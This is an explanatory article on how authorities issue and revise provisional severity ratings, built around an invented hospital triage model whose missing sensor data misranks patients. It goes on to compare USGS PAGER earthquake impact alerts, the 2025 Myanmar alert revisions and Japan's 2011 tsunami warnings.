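# Provisional severity ratings for AI incidents and how to revise them

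## What a provisional severity rating is

A provisional severity rating is what a public authority uses to decide how strongly to react to an artificial intelligence (AI) incident before the facts are established. The authority may hear within hours that an AI system has caused harm, or nearly has, and must decide at once whether to warn the public, send inspectors, call other users of the same system or simply open a file. It may take weeks to establish how many people were hurt, what the cause was and when the trouble began.

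A severity rating is a level or score for how much harm an event has done or could do. It is provisional if the rater issues it before the investigation is complete and marks it as open to change. A revision is a dated change to a published rating, up or down, with a stated reason.

Nuclear regulators have followed this practice for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a seven-level scale for radiation events and sets out the procedure in *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). When details are missing early on, the IAEA recommends a provisional rating based on the available information and the judgement of people who understand the event. A final rating follows, with an explanation of any difference. The IAEA advises against waiting because the media and the public will otherwise speculate.

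### A hospital triage model

Suppose four hospitals use a model to rank emergency patients by how soon a doctor should see them. On a Tuesday morning, a nurse finds a patient with a serious infection near the bottom of the queue. Technicians trace the fault to a new type of bedside monitor. Its oxygen readings never reach the model, and the software substitutes a normal value. The hospitals switch the model off at 11 a.m. and call the health authority at noon. The patient needs extra treatment but will recover.

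Nobody knows when the fault began. The logs go back only nine days and the fault appears on every one of them, but it may have begun as early as eleven weeks ago, when the first of the new monitors arrived. About 20 patients a day use these monitors, so between 180 and 1,540 people may have had a wrong rank. Nobody has yet checked what happened to them.

The authority in this invented case uses a scale from 0 (no harm) to 5. Level 1 is a delay with no effect on health, level 2 a temporary harm, level 3 a lasting injury to one or a few people, level 4 a death or lasting injuries to many, and level 5 several deaths. Written descriptions like these keep two officials from meaning different things by "3". *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a study of AI medical advice, uses a similar scale, with advice to stop taking insulin as an example of level 5 and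 advice to try a saline rinse as an example of level 1.

The levels in that study are ranks, so they cannot be added together. Five problems at level 1 do not make a level 5, so the overall rating is the worst single rating. This rule can miss the combined effect of many small harms. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), allows for an accumulation of smaller incidents to become a serious one. To address this, the medical study gives the number of problem types next to the worst rating.

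### Likelihood, urgency, confidence and the duty to report

Severity is how bad an outcome is, and likelihood is how probable it is. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of both. In the triage case, suppose that each misranked patient has an independent 1-in-500 chance of dying from the delay. The chance of at least one death among *n* patients is then 1 − (499/500)ⁿ, or about 30% for 180 patients and about 95% for 1,540. A death is level 4 in both cases. If the fault ran for the full eleven weeks, the expected number of deaths is about three, so an official could reasonably rate potential harm at level 5. An official who writes "3" because level 5 seems improbable has published a risk score labeled as severity, and readers will think it means a lasting injury.

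Urgency is how soon someone has to act. It fell sharply at the four hospitals when staff switched the model off at 11 a.m., although the harm to earlier patients was just as severe as before. If other hospitals run the same software with the same monitors, the matter is still urgent there. In *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a message format for public warnings, the standards body OASIS requires senders to enter urgency, severity and certainty separately, though they may enter "Unknown" for any of them. The IAEA cautions officials against judging an event's severity by the size of the emergency response, since they may take precautions that the actual release of radiation does not justify.

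Confidence is how sure the rater is of the rating. The OASIS entry for certainty is similar but mostly records likelihood, with "Likely" meaning a probability above roughly 50%. An official can be very confident that an outcome is unlikely, so confidence and likelihood need separate statements. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) grades confidence by the kind of evidence behind an estimate, with direct measurement at the top and expert guesses near the bottom. It gives no estimate where the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts cannot agree, and treats the inability to estimate as a finding. The range of 180 to 1,540 exposed patients spans less than a factor of nine, so the authority can publish it. The authority has much less evidence about how many patients were harmed.

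A reporting form can record some of this information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes linked initial, follow-up and final reports in which the reporter marks dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. It notes that the number of users harmed may be hard to assess when the first report is made.

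Legal reportability, finally, is whether the law requires anyone to report the event, and it is only loosely related to severity. The *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European Medicines Agency's text of an international standard used by drug regulators, defines a reaction to a medicine as "serious" if the patient dies, is at risk of death, needs a hospital stay or suffers lasting disability, among other outcomes. Whether the company must report the case can also depend on whether the product's label already lists the reaction, so the law may treat two equally severe cases differently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI reporting rules mainly cover harm that has already occurred, while California's also cover some dangerous events that precede harm. The triage fault could be rated highly severe and still not be legally reportable.

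### Realised and potential harm

Realised harm is harm that has already occurred, and potential harm is harm the event could still cause or could have caused had it gone differently. At noon on Tuesday, the triage case is rated level 2 for realised harm, because one patient was harmed but will recover, and level 5 for potential harm. Publishing a single number would mislead readers, because a "2" suggests a minor mishap, a "5" suggests that several people have died, and an average describes neither the realised nor the potential harm.

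Potential harm includes both the harm the fault could still cause and the harm it could have caused over eleven weeks. Switching the model off ends most of the first but doesn't change the second. An authority deciding whether to send a warning tonight needs to know the first, while the second matters more to an investigator who wants to know how dangerous the design was.

A near miss is an event that revealed a dangerous failure but caused little or no harm, and institutions classify near misses differently. Perset and Aranda call an event an incident if it caused actual harm and a hazard if the harm was only potential, so they count near misses as hazards. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, count them as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's autonomous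 cars running red lights. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents and reserves "hazard" for a condition of the system that exists before anything happens. Anyone comparing counts from these sources first has to check how each one classifies near misses.

The IAEA decided at the outset that its scale had to cover potential consequences, because most events at nuclear sites hurt nobody and a scale of actual consequences alone would have rated all of those at zero. An event with no actual consequences can reach Level 3 at most. This limit keeps near misses well below Chernobyl, which is at Level 7, but it also puts near misses of quite different gravity at the same level. Rating actual and potential consequences separately avoids this tradeoff.

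They leave open how far the rater should go in imagining worse outcomes. Almost any fault could have killed many people if enough else had gone wrong. For some types of facility, the IAEA has raters count the independent safety layers that remained in place, so an event with several working safeguards rates lower than one with none. In the triage case, the obvious safeguard is the nurses. If they routinely re-examine patients at the bottom of the queue, the fault was less dangerous than the number of misranked patients suggests. If the nurse on Tuesday just happened to walk past, that was luck and should not lower the rating. The drug guideline is stricter and calls a reaction "life-threatening" only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if a more severe form of the reaction might have killed them.

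Some hospitals already rate near misses routinely. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) draws on 7,094 reports from one radiation oncology department between 2012 and 2020. Every week a panel of physicists, physicians, therapists and other specialists scored reports from 0 to 4 on a near-miss risk index, and staff could add text to a report as they learned more. A weekly panel suits a department that wants to learn from its mistakes, but it would be too slow for the authority in the triage case, which has only an afternoon.

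### Errors and blame

Over-alerting means rating an event, or warning about it, more severely than later evidence supports. Under-alerting means rating it less severely than later evidence supports, or not reporting it at all. Both are judgements in hindsight, and neither implies that anyone did a bad job.

Suppose a review of patient records shows that nobody besides the first patient was in danger. The Tuesday rating of 5 for potential harm would then have been too high, but it was reasonable given a fault of unknown age, up to 1,540 exposed patients and no records of what happened to them. Suppose another official had the monitors' delivery dates, ignored them and rated potential harm at 2. The review would support that rating, but it would still be poor work because the official ignored available evidence.

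A reviewer can't tell these officials apart without knowing what each of them knew at the time, which is a good reason to keep every superseded rating with its date and inputs. Blaming raters for every miss would teach them to wait, or to lean towards whichever error their superiors punish less. Similarly, Wei and Heim say that a voluntary reporting system meant for learning fails if the prospect of fines deters people from reporting. But if an office over-alerts nine times out of ten, its method needs fixing, even though each rating may look defensible by itself.

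First figures for realised harm tend to be too low. Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm already on record as a hard lower bound on the true total, so "at least one patient harmed" is a safer statement on Tuesday than "one patient harmed". Even the lower bound assumes that the AI system caused the recorded harm. Paeth and colleagues point out that blaming an AI system for a harm requires a claim about what would have happened without it, which may be impossible to know. The patient with the infection, for example, might have got worse in any queue.

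### Why a rating changes

A rater may revise because new evidence has come in about the same event, because the event itself has changed, or because the scale or its interpretation has changed. Over eight months the triage case might run like this:

| Date | What happens | Realised harm | Potential harm | Confidence | Cause of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The hospitals report one temporary harm and a fault at least nine days old | 2 | 5 | Low | None (first rating) |
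| Day 9 | Backup logs date the fault to eleven weeks ago; records reveal a lasting injury from week five | 3 | 5 | Medium | New evidence |
| Day 16 | The injured patient dies | 4 | 5 | Medium | Change in the event |
| Day 44 | The review of records ends; nurses had reliably caught all but one of the life-threatening errors | 4 | 4 | High | New evidence |
| Month 8 | The authority adopts a new scale, with any death at level 5 | 5 | 5 | High | Change in the scale |

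The first rating contained both kinds of error. The lasting injury already existed on day 1, so the 2 for realised harm was under-alerting by one level, and the 5 for potential harm was over-alerting by one level on the scale then in force. The death on day 16 does not reveal another error, because nobody had died on day 1 and the rating for potential harm had allowed for a death. If an authority publishes only "raised from 3 to 4", the public can't tell whether the authority had missed something or a patient had died.

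Changes of scale are easy to overlook because nothing happens at the hospital. The IAEA's 2009 manual, for example, replaced a 2001 edition, a 2004 clarification on events with fuel damage and additional guidance from 2006. A rating should therefore include the edition of the scale used. Otherwise, someone who plots the triage authority's ratings over several years will think AI incidents got worse in month 8, when only the definition of level 5 changed.

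Some ratings never become fully final. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Logs may also be permanently lost. If the triage hospitals had kept no backups, the authority would have had to close its file with the start date still marked as unknown.

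Other fields have long made first ratings of this kind. Earthquake agencies estimate losses within minutes and can later compare their estimates with a count. Drug regulators have to act before they know for certain whether a medicine caused the harm, and software security teams score flaws that attackers may not have exploited yet. Wei and Heim include pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity among the nine industries from which they draw lessons for AI.

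## Earthquake impact alerts from the US Geological Survey

The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes two provisional ratings soon after a large earthquake anywhere in the world. The magnitude measures the size of the earthquake. The alert level, a colour from green to red, shows the estimated number of deaths and cost of the damage. Only the alert level is a severity rating, since a huge earthquake under an empty desert may harm nobody. But the alert level depends partly on the magnitude, and both can change as data come in.

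### Why the first magnitude changes

For a large earthquake outside the United States, USGS releases a first magnitude within about 20 minutes. This estimate uses data from the closest stations, because some of the seismic waves USGS needs take more than an hour to reach distant ones, and some partner networks send their data minutes or days late. USGS generally revises the magnitude within a few hours, once most of the real-time data have arrived and the slower calculations have finished. It may revise it again days or weeks later, when analysts review the earthquake for the permanent catalogue. In some regions, including California and Alaska, the magnitude can also change within minutes, especially if nobody reviewed the first value before its release.

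An earthquake's estimated magnitude can change noticeably as data from more stations arrive. *Why magnitudes evolve in the minutes after an earthquake*, by Matt Gardine of the Alaska Earthquake Center, gives the example of an earthquake whose magnitude rose from 4.77 with 5 stations to 5.01 with 90. Seismologists calculate a magnitude at each station from the strength of the shaking and the distance to the source, drop the outliers and take a weighted average. A wrong location therefore distorts every station's value. If software places a small earthquake at a depth of 100 kilometres instead of 5, every station seems farther away than it is and the magnitude comes out too high. When an analyst corrects the depth, the magnitude falls even if there are no new recordings.

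The agency may also switch to a different type of magnitude. Local magnitude, the modern form of the Richter scale, works well for smaller earthquakes but is systematically too low above about 6. Moment magnitude represents the energy released and suits large earthquakes better. Gardine's center therefore switches to it as soon as it is available for earthquakes of 6.5 or more, and usually for those of 5.5 or more. USGS routinely calculates up to a dozen types, and two of them can differ by 0.5 for the same earthquake even when both are valid.

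Agencies' magnitude estimates commonly differ by 0.2 or 0.3 units, even for well-recorded earthquakes. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 0.2 units means about twice the energy. For the Myanmar earthquake of 28 March 2025, USGS gave 7.7 and the China Earthquake Networks Center gave 7.9. Cai, Xi and colleagues' *Rapid report of the March 28, 2025 MW 7.9 Myanmar earthquake* uses the 7.9 figure. The Thai Meteorological Department gave 8.2, according to the hazard news site The Watchers (2025).

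A small revision therefore doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. In February 2011, an earthquake near Guy, Arkansas, had a preliminary magnitude of 4.0 after eleven minutes and 3.8 after an hour. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, a public list of serious errors, describes that change as standard procedure.

### From shaking to a colour

PAGER (Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response) is the USGS system that produces the colour. By the time an alert goes out, most of the buildings that will collapse have already collapsed, so PAGER mainly estimates harm that has already occurred but that nobody has counted yet. Counting can take days or weeks after a large disaster (Jaiswal, Wald and Hearne, 2009, *Estimating Casualties for Large Earthquakes Worldwide Using an Empirical Approach*).

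The calculation starts with a ShakeMap, which shows how strongly the ground shook at each place. It uses the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale, on which VII is very strong shaking, VIII severe and IX violent. PAGER lays this map over a population database to find how many people were exposed to each intensity. It then needs a fatality rate, meaning the share of people exposed to a given intensity who die. Jaiswal and colleagues write the rate ν at intensity S as

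ν(S) = Φ[ln(S/θ) / β]

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, and θ and β are numbers fitted to past earthquakes in the country or region. The expected number of deaths E is the rate times the exposed population P, added up over all intensities:

E = Σ ν(S) × P(S)

One worldwide fit in the same work uses earthquakes since 1973 that killed at least ten people, and gives θ = 21.44 and β = 0.30. The table applies those values to an invented earthquake, with only three intensities to keep it short.

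| Intensity | People exposed | Fatality rate | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| VII | 1,500,000 | 0.0095% | 143 |
| VIII | 400,000 | 0.051% | 203 |
| IX | 80,000 | 0.19% | 152 |
| Total | 1,980,000 | | About 500 |

The rate rises about twentyfold from VII to IX, so an error in the shaking map can matter far more than an error in the population data.

Jaiswal and colleagues studied more than 4,500 earthquakes to fit these rates. Only 30 countries had at least four fatal earthquakes in the period, the minimum for a rate of their own. For the rest, the researchers pooled earthquakes from countries with similar buildings, development and climate. They fitted the rates by minimising a combination of two measures of error, because squared differences between estimated and recorded deaths let a few catastrophes dominate the fit, while logarithms of the ratio give more weight to the many small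 earthquakes. Nobody has a comparable record for AI incidents, where even the number of people exposed may be unknown, as in the triage case.

*Rapid Estimation of the Economic Consequences of Global Earthquakes* (Jaiswal and Wald, 2011) estimates economic losses by replacing the number of people exposed with the value of the assets exposed. No worldwide inventory of buildings and their values exists, so the paper multiplies the exposed population by gross domestic product (GDP) per person and then by the country's ratio of wealth to GDP, which is about 15 for the United States and 12 for Turkey. A loss ratio with the same mathematical form as the fatality rate gives the share of that value destroyed at each intensity.

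Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues (2011), in *Earthquake impact scale*, set the thresholds by looking at past earthquakes and the response each had needed:

| Colour | Estimated deaths | Estimated economic loss | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 | Below $1 million | Little or none |
| Yellow | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Regional |
| Orange | 100 to 999 | $100 million to $1 billion | National |
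| Red | 1,000 or more | $1 billion or more | International |

The alerts use two criteria because a strong earthquake in a country with good buildings may kill few people but still do enormous damage. USGS's *Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response*, a guide for users, explains that the alert shows the higher of the two colours. The estimates leave out landslides, liquefaction (soil that behaves like a liquid when shaken) and tsunamis, which is a serious gap for an event like Japan's 2011 Tōhoku earthquake.

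### The chance of a neighbouring colour

Next to the colour, USGS prints a histogram with the probability of each range of losses. This is a statement of confidence, separate from the rating itself. PAGER treats its estimate e as the median of a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the death toll follows a normal curve. The probability that the toll d lies between a and b is

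P(a < d ≤ b) = Φ[(ln b − ln e)/ζ] − Φ[(ln a − ln e)/ζ]

The spread ζ comes from running the model on a country's past earthquakes and measuring how far the estimates missed the recorded deaths.

If ζ is 1.5, the invented earthquake with a median of 500 deaths has about a 54% probability of an orange alert, 32% of a red one and 14% of a yellow or green one. The upper edge of orange is 1,000 deaths, and (ln 1,000 − ln 500)/1.5 is 0.46, which leaves 32% of the probability above that edge. The lower edge is 100 deaths, and the same calculation gives −1.07, which leaves 14% below.

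An aid agency that saw only the colour would miss a one-in-three chance that it needs to prepare an international response. The average of this distribution is about 1,540 deaths, well into red, because a small chance of a very high toll pulls it up. With a wider spread (ζ = 2.5), the estimate of 500 would still be orange, but red would be more likely (39%) than orange (35%).

These percentages depend on the errors being lognormal. Jaiswal and colleagues tested this on 194 earthquakes and reported that the data passed, with a discrepancy of 0.068 against a limit of 0.098. Their own formula for the limit, 0.886/√194, gives 0.064, so the data narrowly fail. The lognormal curve is still a fair approximation, but it isn't reliable enough to distinguish a 2% chance from a 4% chance at its far end.

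### How accurate the alerts are

*Accuracy Analysis of U.S. Geological Survey PAGER Alerts* (Corrette, Marano and colleagues, 2020) compared PAGER's estimates with recorded deaths and losses from earthquakes since 2010. The alert colour was correct for most earthquakes with few deaths. For those with many deaths, the estimates were within a factor of ten, and they improved as USGS refined the shaking maps. By the study's standard, emergency managers need estimates within a factor of ten. The orange range also spans a factor of ten, so an estimate that meets this standard can still give the wrong colour.

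*PAGER 2.0* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives a larger and more recent count of 10,513 alerts, produced between September 2010 and December 2025. In their final versions, 10,063 were green, 333 yellow, 72 orange and 45 red. Jaiswal puts accuracy at 95% and attributes it mainly to PAGER's ability to separate earthquakes with little or no impact from the rest.

That is useful for a duty officer who would otherwise have to look into hundreds of harmless earthquakes a year, but it is weak evidence about the serious ones. About 96% of the alerts were green, and a 5% error rate over all 10,513 would mean about 526 wrong alerts, enough to include all 450 that were yellow, orange or red. To know how far to trust a red alert, a user needs the error rate for red alerts alone.

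Jaiswal finds that the economic estimates appear to be too low and are more uncertain than the estimates of deaths, though reliable figures to check them against are scarce and sometimes biased. In the fits by Jaiswal and Wald, ζ is 1.3 for Turkey, so roughly two-thirds of recorded losses there should fall within a factor of four of the estimate. For Italy, ζ is 2.39, which raises the factor to eleven. The true cost of an earthquake is also rarely known until years later, so a revised estimate may have no firm figure to converge on.

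### Adding the first death counts

Reports of deaths start to arrive within hours of an earthquake, and *Near real-time updating of pager loss estimates* (Engler, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2021) uses them to correct the model. Early counts are usually too low. In China, half of the deaths are typically certified within 23 hours, 80% within 77 hours and 99% within 164 hours, according to *Rapid estimation of earthquake fatalities in China using an empirical regression method*. An official who replaced the model's estimate with the latest count would set the alert too low for days.

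Bayesian updating avoids this by treating the early count as uncertain evidence about the final toll. In a simple version, m is the logarithm of PAGER's median, c is the logarithm of the final toll that the count implies, and τ is the uncertainty of c. The new estimate is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each one is:

m′ = (m/ζ² + c/τ²) / (1/ζ² + 1/τ²)

Suppose officials have counted 1,000 dead 23 hours after the invented earthquake. If counts at that stage are usually about half the final toll, the final toll would be about 2,000. With τ at 0.7, this estimate is much more precise than the model's, so the new median is close to it, at about 1,560. The chance of red rises from 32% to 76%, and the alert turns red.

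Engler and colleagues found in tests that updating brought the alert to the correct level within the first 24 hours, even when they assumed that PAGER had started two levels off. Updating also reduces the swings when USGS revises the shaking map. The method was not yet in use when they wrote, and they expected that it would be difficult to get usable counts and judge how credible each one was.

Jaiswal's plans for PAGER 2.0 add a second, more detailed estimate for earthquakes rated orange or above. A prototype produces this estimate after about three hours, with results by district, and the launch is planned for December 2027. The quick first rating therefore also determines which earthquakes get further analysis.

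### Myanmar, March 2025

The earthquake struck central Myanmar, near Mandalay, at 12:50 p.m. local time on 28 March 2025. USGS issued a red alert and then revised the probabilities several times. Each version of a PAGER alert is numbered and timestamped, and USGS tells users to look for the latest one. Two news articles gave different estimates without version numbers. Malay Mail (2025) reported a 35% chance of between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths. The Asia Business Daily's headline, *Shallow Epicenter Raises 35% Probability of Over 100,000 Deaths*, gave the same probability for a toll at least ten times higher. That article called its figures "final", although USGS later changed them.

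| Version | 1,000 to 10,000 deaths | 10,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 | Implied median | Official toll at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March, early alert | 35% | Not reported | Not reported | Low thousands | Not reported |
| 29 March, 12:50 a.m. | 22% | 35% | 36% | About 40,000 | 144 |
| 16 April | 18% | 34% | 44% | About 70,000 | Over 3,500 |

The medians are rough calculations from the published percentages. On 29 March, about 29% of the probability lay below 10,000 deaths and 64% below 100,000. Entering these into the histogram formula gives a median of about 40,000 and a ζ of about 2.5. With a spread that wide, a tenfold range can have a probability of at most about 35%, and only if the median is near the middle of the range. The early alert therefore implies a median in the low thousands.

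The magnitude stayed at 7.7 throughout, but the shaking map changed. An early PAGER estimate in ReliefWeb's *Myanmar* (2025), a United Nations disaster page, listed up to 7,000 people as exposed to violent shaking. The Watchers later reported 2,681,000. The fault rupture was far longer than usual for an earthquake of this size. USGS put the surface rupture at about 460 kilometres, and *Ultralong, supershear rupture of the 2025 Mw 7.7 Mandalay earthquake* (2025) gives 475, more than twice the length expected for that magnitude.

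The death toll was far lower than the revised median. *M7.7 Myanmar Earthquake* (Rodgers, Günay and colleagues, 2025), an engineering survey that also gives the 16 April probabilities, says state media had reported 3,770 deaths by 29 April and opposition media had counted 4,484 by 18 May. Some other counts exceed 5,000. In September, *Myanmar, M7.7 Earthquake in Mandalay* (AHA Centre, 2025), a page from the Southeast Asian disaster agency, still listed about 3,800 dead and 351 missing. Fighting and government restrictions kept outsiders away from some of the worst-hit areas, so the true toll may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to reach 70,000.

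USGS improved its map of the shaking, but its estimate of deaths got worse. Two errors had probably cancelled out in the early alert, which showed too little violent shaking and used too high a fatality rate. Jaiswal and Wald's data contain no earthquake deaths in Myanmar from 1980 to 2008 apart from those in the 2004 tsunami, so the rate presumably came mostly from other countries. Replacing the map was still the right decision, because nobody could have known on 28 March that the older map would give a better estimate of deaths.

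The toll was within the forecast range. The 16 April version implies roughly a one-in-eight chance of 3,800 deaths or fewer, and one such outcome cannot show that the probabilities were wrong. The red rating was correct from the start, but red has no upper limit, so it would have been equally correct for 1,000 deaths or 200,000. A wide top level keeps the rating stable, but aid agencies can learn little from it about how much to send.

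Using early death counts to update the alert might have made it less accurate. The 144 deaths reported by the end of the first day were about 4% of the later official toll. On 2 April, five days after the earthquake, the official count was 2,719 according to the research group COAR (2025), which was 72% of the toll at the end of the month. In China, it would typically have been well above 80% by then. An updating rule based on how quickly deaths are counted in China would have projected a final toll in the hundreds from the 144 deaths, and might have lowered a correct red alert to orange.

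An agency can also rate severity too low if it rates each event in a series separately. Two very large earthquakes hit southern Türkiye within hours of each other on 6 February 2023, killing more than 50,000 people. Goldberg, Taymaz and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Rapid characterization of the February 2023 Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, earthquake sequence* that PAGER had probably underestimated the whole sequence because it does not consider repeated shaking. A combined map of the strongest shaking at each place across all the earthquakes would have raised the final estimate to 30,000 deaths and $51 billion in economic losses.

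### The public list of errors

Some published alerts are mistakes, and USGS keeps these apart from ordinary revisions in its errata list. The Arkansas earthquake of 2011 had its magnitude changed from 4.0 to 3.8, which was an ordinary revision, but it is on the list because a software fault posted it a second time with a magnitude of 4.7. USGS explains in the list that faster releases bring more false alarms, and that stricter quality checks have held back information about real earthquakes.

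In December 2016, a regional system submitted a magnitude 3.5 earthquake in Baja California, Mexico, as magnitude 8.0, which would have released more than five million times as much energy. A PAGER alert followed, and USGS had to remove it.

On 29 and 30 May 2015, seismic waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan reached northern California, where automatic software mistook them for several local earthquakes and sent out alerts. Seismologists on duty quickly deleted the false events, those of 29 May within 15 minutes. But a fault in the distribution software stopped the deletion notices from going out, so the service that had sent the alerts by email and text message did not tell recipients they were false.

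## Japan's 2011 tsunami warning and later false earthquake alarms

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issued a tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the largest ever recorded in Japan. Its forecast wave heights were far too low, and big waves were already reaching the coast by the time it finished correcting the forecasts for the worst-hit prefectures. About 20,000 people died or went missing. A PAGER alert mostly estimates harm that has already occurred, but people can still escape after a tsunami warning, so a first rating that is too low can lead to deaths.

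A tsunami can strike Japan within minutes of an earthquake, which leaves no time to simulate it afterwards. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) therefore keeps a database of more than 100,000 tsunamis simulated in advance, as Ozaki (2011) describes in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*. Software calculates the earthquake's location and magnitude, finds the closest matches in the database and uses them to forecast a wave height for each of 66 coastal regions. If the calculated magnitude is too low, the forecast heights will be too low as well.

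### The warning of 11 March 2011

The earthquake struck at 14:46. The forecasts below come from the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013).

| Time | Basis | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima | Aomori (Pacific coast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | Magnitude of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m | 1 m |
| 15:14 | Offshore buoy | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| 15:31 | Buoys and coastal gauges | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | 8 m |

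The buoy, about 10 kilometres off the Iwate coast, measures sea level by GPS. It recorded a rapid rise at about 15:10, and the first large waves reached the coast at around 15:30. Residents had roughly 40 minutes between the first forecast and the waves, and for 24 of those minutes the forecast for Iwate was 3 metres.

Ozaki lists five more upgrades, the final one at 3:20 the next morning, when warnings or advisories covered Japan's entire coastline. JMA cancelled the last of these warnings and advisories at 17:58 on 13 March.

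JMA took longer to correct the magnitude than the wave heights. It raised the magnitude to 8.4 at 16:00, published 8.8 at 17:48 and settled on 9.0 two days later. It used none of these values for its warnings, because it had already issued much higher wave forecasts based on measurements of the sea.

Coastal gauges recorded waves of at least 9.3 metres at Soma in Fukushima, 8.6 at Ayukawa in Miyagi and 8.5 at Miyako in Iwate. The waves may have been higher, because the tsunami damaged the gauges or cut off their data. JMA later found traces of water up to 16 metres high at Ofunato in Iwate.

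JMA also puts each region in a broad category. Its first warning put Miyagi, Iwate and Fukushima in the top category, "Major Tsunami". Aomori's Pacific coast and the coast of Ibaraki and Chiba, farther south, started in a lower category, but JMA had raised them to the top one by 15:31. For the three worst-hit prefectures, as with the red alert for Myanmar, the broad rating was correct even though the detailed estimate was badly wrong.

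### Why the first magnitude was too low

JMA calculates its fast magnitude from the strongest of the seismic waves that each take up to about five seconds to pass. Above a magnitude of about 8, larger earthquakes mainly produce stronger slow waves, so the fast magnitude levels off, which seismologists call saturation. A reading of 7.9 could come from an earthquake of about that size or from one of magnitude 9.0, which releases about 45 times as much energy.

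JMA also saw support for its magnitude estimate in the fact that researchers expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in the region. This match was weak evidence, because a saturated method would have given a similar figure for a much larger earthquake.

Moment magnitude accounts for the slower waves, but JMA needs about 15 minutes to calculate it. On 11 March the shaking exceeded the range of most of Japan's broadband seismometers, which record these waves, so JMA had to use data from abroad to calculate a magnitude of 8.8. JMA says it did this at about 15:40, while Ozaki gives the time as 17:30.

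Japan had some better data. *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities* (Ando, Ishida and colleagues, 2013) describes pressure gauges on the seabed 46 and 76 kilometres offshore. One detected a tsunami of 2 metres at 14:55 and 5.2 metres at 15:00. By Green's law, a formula for how waves grow in shallower water, those readings implied about 12 and 30 metres at the coast. JMA was receiving the data live but had no procedure for using gauges so far offshore to update warnings. It authorised their use a year later.

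An observatory at Matsushiro also estimated the magnitude at 9.0, using a system for overseas earthquakes. According to the news report *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*, a JMA official said the system was outside the agency's routine and that "we could not have used it even if we had been informed of it."

### Who heard the higher forecasts

Many residents never heard that the forecasts had gone up. In July, Japan's Cabinet Office, Fire and Disaster Management Agency and JMA interviewed 870 evacuees about tsunami warnings and information. Only about half had heard any tsunami information or call to evacuate before they left. Among those who answered a question about the higher forecasts, 37% in Iwate, 26% in Miyagi and 43% in Fukushima had heard them. Fewer than half of the evacuees answered that question, so the share among all of them may be lower.

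The most common reason for missing a revised warning, given by 44% in Iwate and 47% in Miyagi, was being too busy evacuating to listen, so missing one was not always harmful. Others had lost power or said that the town's loudspeakers never broadcast the new figures. *Knowledge Note 2-6* from GFDRR, a disaster fund at the World Bank, reports that power and communication failures also kept the revised warnings from reaching some local governments.

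Radio stations were often slow to broadcast the raised tsunami forecast. In *Features of Tsunami Evacuation of Organizations and Individuals*, Goto (2020) traced what residents of a low-lying part of Ishinomaki, in Miyagi, could have heard on the radio during the blackout. JMA raised its forecast of the tsunami's height 28 minutes after the earthquake. An FM station in Sendai broadcast the new height at 35 minutes and the national broadcaster NHK at 46. A major station in the prefecture never broadcast it, and the local community station was off the air. The tsunami arrived at 56 minutes, which left NHK's listeners about ten minutes to reach a hill.

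It is harder to establish how many people stayed because the first forecast was low. In the government survey, 31% of the Iwate evacuees who had heard a forecast height thought they did not need to evacuate, compared with 15% in Miyagi, where the first forecast was twice as high. This difference is consistent with a low forecast reassuring people, although the two coasts also differ in terrain and sea defences. The survey could not include anyone who had stayed and died, so it may understate the effect.

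Ando and colleagues interviewed 150 survivors, mostly in Iwate, and warn that the sample doesn't represent the whole disaster area. Of the 103 who did not evacuate at once, 46% had expected a small tsunami. When 52 people explained why, 27 cited the tsunami of 1960, 22 cited earlier warnings after which little had happened, and 17 cited nearby breakwaters. Only four gave "tsunami warning" as a separate reason. The researchers conclude that the low forecast delayed evacuation, but judging by their figures, past experience seems to have mattered more.

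In *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*, Cyranoski quotes Akira Nagai, head of JMA's earthquake and tsunami observations division, as acknowledging that the mistaken forecast "led to a slow evacuation". In its 2013 account, the agency says only that the low forecast heights may have contributed to the delays.

A more accurate forecast would not have saved everyone. In the part of Ishinomaki that Goto studied, the tsunami was about 6 metres high, matching JMA's first forecast for Miyagi, but 11% of the residents still died or went missing. The city's hazard map had shown most of the area as safe from tsunamis. Loudspeakers broadcast the alert 12 times, but only 27% of the residents who answered a later postal survey had heard and understood it.

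### The 2013 switch from numbers to words

JMA introduced a new warning system on 7 March 2013 that kept the three-minute target and added checks for saturation. One check estimates moment magnitude from accelerometers, which are less likely to go off scale during strong shaking. In 2011, it would have produced an estimate of 8.8 within 140 seconds. Another check uses the size of the area that shook strongly.

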